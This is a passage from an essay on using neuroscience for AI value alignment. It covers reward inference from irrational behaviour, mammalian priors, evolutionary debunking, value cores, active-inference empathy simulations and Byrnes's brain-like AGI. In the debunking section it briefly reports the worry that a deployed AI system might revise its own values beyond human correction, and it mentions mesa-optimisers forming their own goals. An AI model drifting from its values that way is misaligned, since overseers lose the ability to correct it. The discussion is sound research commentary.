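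The example with 1,024 hypotheses assumed that every observation counts against every false hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this assumption fails once the learner allows for human irrationality. They describe a person with two objects. The reward function *R* is what the person wants. The planner *p* turns wants into actions, and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the resulting behaviour, the policy π, where

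*p*(*R*) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. A man who buys bread every morning may like bread and shop sensibly, may hate bread and always do the opposite of what serves him, or may want nothing and buy bread regardless. With a suitable planner, each explanation fits everything he has done and predicts everything he will do, so more observations cannot show which is correct.

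Scientists usually deal with rival explanations of this kind by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. This does not rescue the learner. The explanation on which the man does the opposite of what he wants is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only reverses the planner and the reward:

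(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

Other absurd explanations are probably simpler than the sensible one. If the man's reward is just for doing whatever he does, the program doesn't have to describe his biases. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. They argued, but did not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex because it has to record how far each bias distorts each decision. Without further assumptions, a machine that acts on the wrong reward function could cause a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

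The learner needs normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. It cannot get these from observation alone. In an online discussion of Sarma and Hay's paper, one reader asked whether mammalian values could be such assumptions, and another thought they could, though probably not in every case.

That answer seems right. A prior based on the care system would give a very low probability to the idea that parents want their children to suffer, which would break the tie between a reward function and its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also give a reason to look inside the head. In their example, Alice calls a bet in poker. She may want to win Bob's money, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have misjudged his cards. Her call fits both motives, but an observer could tell them apart by looking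 at the program she runs, provided that the observer knew what its variables meant. For a human being, the equivalent is knowing what activity in a given brain circuit means, which affective neuroscience tries to find out.

But the neuroscientists who label these circuits also rely on behaviour. They infer that a circuit is rewarding partly because an animal will work to switch it on. An animal that always did the opposite of what it wanted would work just as hard to switch on a circuit it hated. To rule this out, neuroscientists have to assume that animals mostly pursue what they like. Nobody seriously doubts this assumption, but inferring what an animal wants from its behaviour depends mostly on it, and an engineer could build it into a machine without referring to the brain. The seven systems then add detail about what mammals like.

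Panksepp's emotional systems add little about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A learner needs information about the size of such effects to tell a preference from a mistake, and Panksepp's list doesn't provide it. That information belongs under human cognition in Sarma and Hay's scheme.

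### Cognition and culture as placeholders

Some of the same online readers complained that "human cognition" and "human culture" looked like placeholders for everything complicated. One reader found the paper useful for carrying ideas between disciplines but could not see what to do next. Another wanted a defence of the three-part division.

The complaint is fair, as Sarma and Hay's own example of the robot that cooks the family pet shows. A care system may help explain how people become attached to an animal, but not why a family loves its dog and eats its pigs, which depends largely on culture. A robot could therefore understand mammalian emotion perfectly and still not know which animals a family would eat.

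Sarma, Safron and Hay were offering a starting point, though, and other people had begun to work on the missing parts. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, which the 2018 paper cites, defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward will eventually follow from a situation. This suggests a way to join the components. Inherited systems would supply the basic rewards, and experience, including culture, would teach each person which situations lead to them. The dog would have a high value because of years of companionship. This is still only an outline, but it gives researchers something specific to look for, unlike the phrase "several millennia of human social and cultural evolution".

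### Why an evolved value may not be a good one

A further objection would apply even to a machine that learned exactly what people value, because evolution shaped many of those values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain this objection with a thought experiment. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values: if natural selection produced a value regardless of whether it was correct, its origin gives us no reason to trust it.

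Some of these arguments target all of morality. Dale and Saad consider those arguably the least plausible, and give more modest examples that target retribution or favouring one's own species. They do not discuss Sarma and Hay's proposal, but it is an obvious target for the modest arguments. Rage is one of Panksepp's seven systems and plausibly feeds the desire for revenge, and group affiliation is on the 2018 list.

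Sarma and Hay could reply that a prior only predicts what people want, without endorsing it. A system that understands rage may be better at recognising when someone is about to send a message they will regret. This reply is good but incomplete, because an aligned system also has to act on human values, so it must decide whether to serve the anger or the later regret. People settle such conflicts by reflecting on their own motives. This reflection falls into the third category of the 2018 list, and the paper gives no method for weighing it against a drive.

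Dale and Saad also warn that a capable AI system might encounter a debunking argument after its release and change its values in response. Hiding the relevant facts would probably fail, since they are scattered throughout what such a system learns. Inverse reinforcement learning would not solve the problem by itself, because experts disagree about these arguments and there is no large, uncontroversial set of good responses to learn from. Dale and Saad conclude that a system should err towards changing its values too little, because a bad response to one philosophical argument could make a safe system dangerous, while a good response would not be enough to make a dangerous system safe.

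A system with an explicitly mammalian prior would be somewhat more exposed to this danger, because its designers would have supplied the argument's first premise, that evolution produced these values. For inverse reinforcement learning, Dale and Saad advise adding a way for people to correct the system when it goes wrong, and a system with a better prior would still need one.

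## Later programmes that use neuroscience for alignment, and where they disagree

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a long roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, assesses eight ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer and draws on both halves of the 2018 paper. The chapter on simulated animals presents the paper as a programme for studying how intelligence and values emerge in agents with bodies. Sarma and colleagues had promised less than that, as they mainly wanted to use the simulated worm and fly as platforms for AI research. A later chapter, on the brain's goals, cites the paper for the idea of grounding value alignment in neuropsychology, and repeats Sarma and Hay's division of human values into three components.

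Mineault and colleagues also recommend finding the simplest animals whose deep-brain structures correspond to those of mammals, so that research on motives can inform detailed simulations. This is close to the 2018 paper's claim about coupling the two tracks, and it is concrete enough to start on. They cite nobody there, so they may have arrived at the idea independently.

### Value cores

Safron and Hay, with three new co-authors, turned from mammalian emotion to active inference, a theory in which perception and action are two ways of reducing the mismatch between an agent's model and what it senses. If an agent predicts warmth but feels cold, it can revise the prediction or put on a coat. The theory also treats preferences as predictions. The agent assigns a high probability to the observations it prefers and acts to bring them about.

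In *Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment* (2022), Safron, Sheikhbahaee and colleagues define a value core as a fairly stable state that an agent keeps trying to return to, in imagination and in action. It forms as the agent makes choices, its preferences change with experience, and the new preferences shape its next choices. Eventually the preferences reinforce themselves and amount to something like a personality. In the title, outer alignment means giving a system the right objective, and inner alignment means making sure that the trained system pursues it.

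Such a loop can make an agent's values stable, but whether those values are good depends largely on where they start. In a made-up example, an agent either helps or walks past each stranger it meets. It keeps one tally for helping and one for walking past, chooses at random in proportion to the tallies, and adds one to the tally for whichever it chose. If both tallies start at one, the agent will settle into a steady rate of helping, but every rate from never to always is equally likely. If the designer starts the tallies at nine for helping and one for walking past, the chance that the agent ends up helping less than half the time is only 1 in 512. The designer therefore still has to choose a good prior, as in Sarma and Hay's original proposal.

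The 2018 paper suggested that a designer might deliberately tie goals to intelligence. Safron and colleagues go further, describing the two as "entangled (rather than orthogonal)" in active inference agents. The invented agent is a reason to doubt this, because the same learning rule works equally well for kindness and indifference. Safron and colleagues also see promise in mesa-optimisers, trained systems that develop their own goals, which most safety researchers regard as a danger. They suggest that this could be one of the best routes to safety if the goals form well.

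All of this is a proposal. The subtitle contains the word "simulating", but the abstract gives no simulation result.

### Predicting other people and caring about them

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, cite the value-cores paper and did run simulations. Their agents choose the action with the lowest score on this formula:

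*G*(social) = (1 − λ) × *G*(self) + λ × *G*(other)

Here *G*(self) is the agent's own expected loss, *G*(other) is its partner's, and λ, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight given to the partner's loss. Some agents also score actions higher if they would reveal more about the partner.

The agents played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability *q*. Cooperating then costs the agent 1 + *q* points on average and gives the partner an extra 4 − *q*. With the weights included, cooperation has an advantage of 5λ − 1 − *q*, so the agent prefers it when

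λ > (1 + *q*) / 5

The threshold is 0.4 when the partner is certain to cooperate and 0.2 when the partner is certain to defect. It is lower against a defector because the agent loses 1 point by cooperating and the partner gains 4, whereas against a cooperator the agent loses 2 and the partner gains 3. Above 0.4, the agent prefers to cooperate whatever it expects its partner to do.

When both agents had the same λ, they both cooperated in 20% of rounds at λ = 0.3, 53% at 0.4 and 83% at 0.5. Pairs with λ = 0 never both cooperated, with or without a module that learned to predict their partners. With the module and λ = 0.6, both agents cooperated in 95% of rounds.

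An agent with λ = 0.6 earned 4.99 points a round less than its partner when that partner was selfish. In a separate test, the agent kept cooperating with a partner that always defected, even though it predicted the defections almost perfectly. Planning ahead could help cooperation, depending on the partner. With λ at 0.3, agents facing tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, cooperated 47% of the time when they looked one move ahead and 95% when they looked two ahead.

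These results suggest that the argument for better priors is incomplete. A good prior helps a machine predict what people want, but the selfish agents predicted their partners and still defected. Russell proposes giving the machine no purpose except realising human values, which amounts to setting λ to 1. Somebody still has to build in that purpose and make sure it persists through training.

The study does not address the harder parts of alignment. Albarracin and colleagues set each agent's λ by hand and gave it the payoffs for both players. Some agents had to infer how much weight their partner put on others, but none had to work out which outcomes were good for the partner, and none formed a value core. The simulations are also weak evidence for active inference specifically, because the agents choose actions by calculating payoffs, and Albarracin and colleagues expect any design that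 separates prediction from valuation to behave the same way. For a possible source of concern for others, they cite work that Safron co-wrote in 2025 with Leonardo Christov-Moore and others, on the idea that an agent must have bodily needs of its own before it can care reliably about anyone else.

### Byrnes and the reward function

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes looks for the source of that concern in the human brain. He studies brain-like AGI, meaning general AI whose learning and motivation algorithms are similar to the brain's. He does not recommend building it, but he thinks researchers are working towards it and may succeed.

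According to Byrnes's *New version of intro to brain like agi safety* (2026), the cortex and several other brain regions learn from scratch, starting without useful knowledge. A steering system, roughly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the innate rewards that make pain bad and food good when one is hungry. Byrnes traces all human desires, including the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to these rewards. One of his arguments is that MuZero, a program that learns games by trial and error and planning, would make random moves forever if an engineer fixed its reward at zero. Another is that researchers have found small groups of hypothalamic cells in rodents that organise parenting and aggression, and he expects to find the same in humans.

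Anyone who builds a brain-like AGI will have to write its reward function, and nobody knows what that function should be. Byrnes therefore gives top priority to reverse-engineering human social instincts. This means finding out what triggers each innate reaction, what the reaction does, and how lifetime learning turns these reactions into moral behaviour. He also wants a field of reward function design, because researchers have put far more effort into maximising rewards than into choosing them. In 2025 he sketched two candidates for human social drives, which he calls sympathy reward and approval reward.

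Byrnes's approach resembles the top-down half of the 2018 paper but requires more detailed neuroscience. Panksepp's list identifies a care system, but Byrnes wants to know exactly what has to happen in the brain before care produces a reward, in enough detail to write it as code. Sarma and Hay wanted to help a machine guess what people value, while Byrnes would make something like human sympathy one of the machine's own motives. If that worked, the machine would have the concern for others that the selfish agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma lacked.

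### What the roadmap thinks is feasible

Three of the eight routes that Mineault and colleagues assess bear directly on the 2018 programme.

Embodied digital twins are models that learn to predict an animal's next brain activity and behaviour from what came before, and then control a virtual body. Mineault and colleagues expect considerable progress within a few years. Free archives already hold about 100,000 hours of neural recordings, and the number of neurons that researchers can image at once doubles roughly every 1.6 years. The safety case is much less certain. Mineault and colleagues hope that fitting a model to brain data would steer designers towards the few possible intelligent systems that would behave safely, but they accept that this premise needs careful examination.

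The biophysically detailed models that the 2018 paper proposed for small animals are far harder to build for humans. Extrapolating from cost estimates for the mouse, Mineault and colleagues put the price of mapping a whole human brain by electron microscopy at $20 trillion to $59 trillion. In the mouse, more than 97% of the budget would pay for people to check the computer's tracing of neurons. Molecular barcodes that distinguish neurons under a light microscope might remove most of that work. If they do, a human map could cost less than $1 billion and take less than ten years, but the methods still have technical problems to overcome.

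Running the model would be another problem. Detailed models of 30,000 to 50,000 neurons need about 500 processor-core hours to simulate one second. At the same rate per neuron, simulating one second of a human brain would take around a billion core-hours. Researchers have already simulated networks on the scale of the human brain with much simpler neurons, but nobody knows how much they can simplify the neurons before the simulation loses whatever matters for safety.

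The third route is to infer the brain's loss functions. A loss is a number that a learning system is trained to reduce, like a reward with the sign reversed. Researchers could train artificial networks on different objectives and see which network most resembles the brain. They could also infer human rewards from behaviour and brain activity, or catalogue evolutionarily ancient drives and test them in artificial agents. Engineers could then keep the drives they wanted and leave out aggression or the pursuit of power. Comparing networks with brains has worked well for sight, hearing and movement, but other regions matter more for motives, and Mineault and colleagues say those remain difficult to understand.

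### Whole brains or steering systems

Bostrom thought a digital copy of a whole human brain might inherit human motives. Mineault and colleagues point out that these include aggression and power-seeking, but add that emulations need only be safer than the alternatives to be an improvement. They prefer to copy selected features, and to study the brain at several levels of detail because nobody yet knows which details matter.

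How much of the brain one needs to copy depends largely on whether the cortex learns from scratch. If it does, a copied cortex is mostly a record of what one person has learned, and the steering system is the part worth understanding. Byrnes acknowledges that many evolutionary psychologists disagree that the cortex learns from scratch, as do cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum. The roadmap's chapter on evolution also disagrees, and describes the genome as a compressed record of ancestral experience that gives the brain useful knowledge before any learning begins. The genome holds about a gigabyte, at least a hundred thousand times too little to list every connection in the brain, but this does not settle the argument because a gigabyte has room for general wiring rules and reward circuits. If the innate knowledge is extensive, a machine with human rewards but without that knowledge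 could develop values that few people would recognise.

On Byrnes's view, the zebrafish is the most useful of the three animals in the 2018 paper, because worms and flies have no hypothalamus. A mouse would be even better for studying parental care, but it would be much harder to simulate.

### Capabilities and time

Research on the brain might make AI more powerful before it makes AI safer. Byrnes separates how the brain learns from what it finds rewarding, and estimates that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on learning and almost none that directly address the reward function. The 2018 programme covers both subjects. Simulating animals to improve AI algorithms mostly helps researchers build capable systems, while research on emotion mostly concerns what goals those systems should have. The division is imperfect, since a reward for curiosity can also make an agent more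 capable.

Sarma and colleagues had already replied that biologists would pursue the simulations anyway, and Byrnes takes a similar view of brain-like AGI. But if biologists don't need safety researchers' help with the simulations, those researchers can do more good by working on the neglected question of rewards. Mineault and colleagues say they favour approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. Embodied digital twins don't obviously meet that criterion, because they use much the same components as ordinary AI and their advocates hope they will speed up progress in both fields.

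When pressed for a specific estimate, Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he allows that it could take less time or more. Even the optimistic ten-year estimate for mapping a human connectome would use up a good part of that time, and the connectome is only a first step. Biologists have had the worm's connectome for decades and are still working on a convincing simulation. Working out a few social instincts is a smaller task, but it could still take decades, and Byrnes does not claim to know how long it would take.

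### AI that is not like a brain

Byrnes's programme matters most if powerful AI turns out to be brain-like. He argues that large language models, which learn mainly by imitating human text, use a very different kind of algorithm from brain-like AI. Imitation may explain why they usually follow instructions sensibly, so their good behaviour is weak evidence that a system that learns from rewards would also behave well. Byrnes also thinks imitation stops them from working out things far beyond what people already know.

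That limit is doubtful for current models, because developers now train them with rewards as well as by imitation, and rewards can reinforce solutions that no human text contains. For the same reason, Byrnes's work on rewards could be useful even if the most powerful systems are built from language models.

In their 2018 paper, Sarma and colleagues observed that AI systems struggled to learn concepts from a few examples, and suggested that the cause might be a lack of sensorimotor grounding, the experience of sensing and moving through a world. Mineault and colleagues still lean towards this view and think human intelligence probably grew out of circuits for controlling the body. Byrnes thinks the body matters less, and mentions the writer Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), who was quadriplegic from birth. He adds that engineers could give an AI a virtual body if it needed one.

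OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model trained only on text, provided an early test of the suggestion. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues gave it one made-up word with a definition and an example sentence. They then defined another made-up word and asked for a sentence, and GPT-3 generally used the word sensibly. It also learned many other tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without further training.

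GPT-3 had no body, so these results count against the idea that AI needs animal-like bodily experience to learn a new concept from a few examples. Defenders of the idea could reply that GPT-3 had first processed far more text than any person could read, and that bodily experience would have made much of that text unnecessary. They would have to show that a model with more experience of sensing and moving learns new concepts from fewer examples than an otherwise similar model with less.
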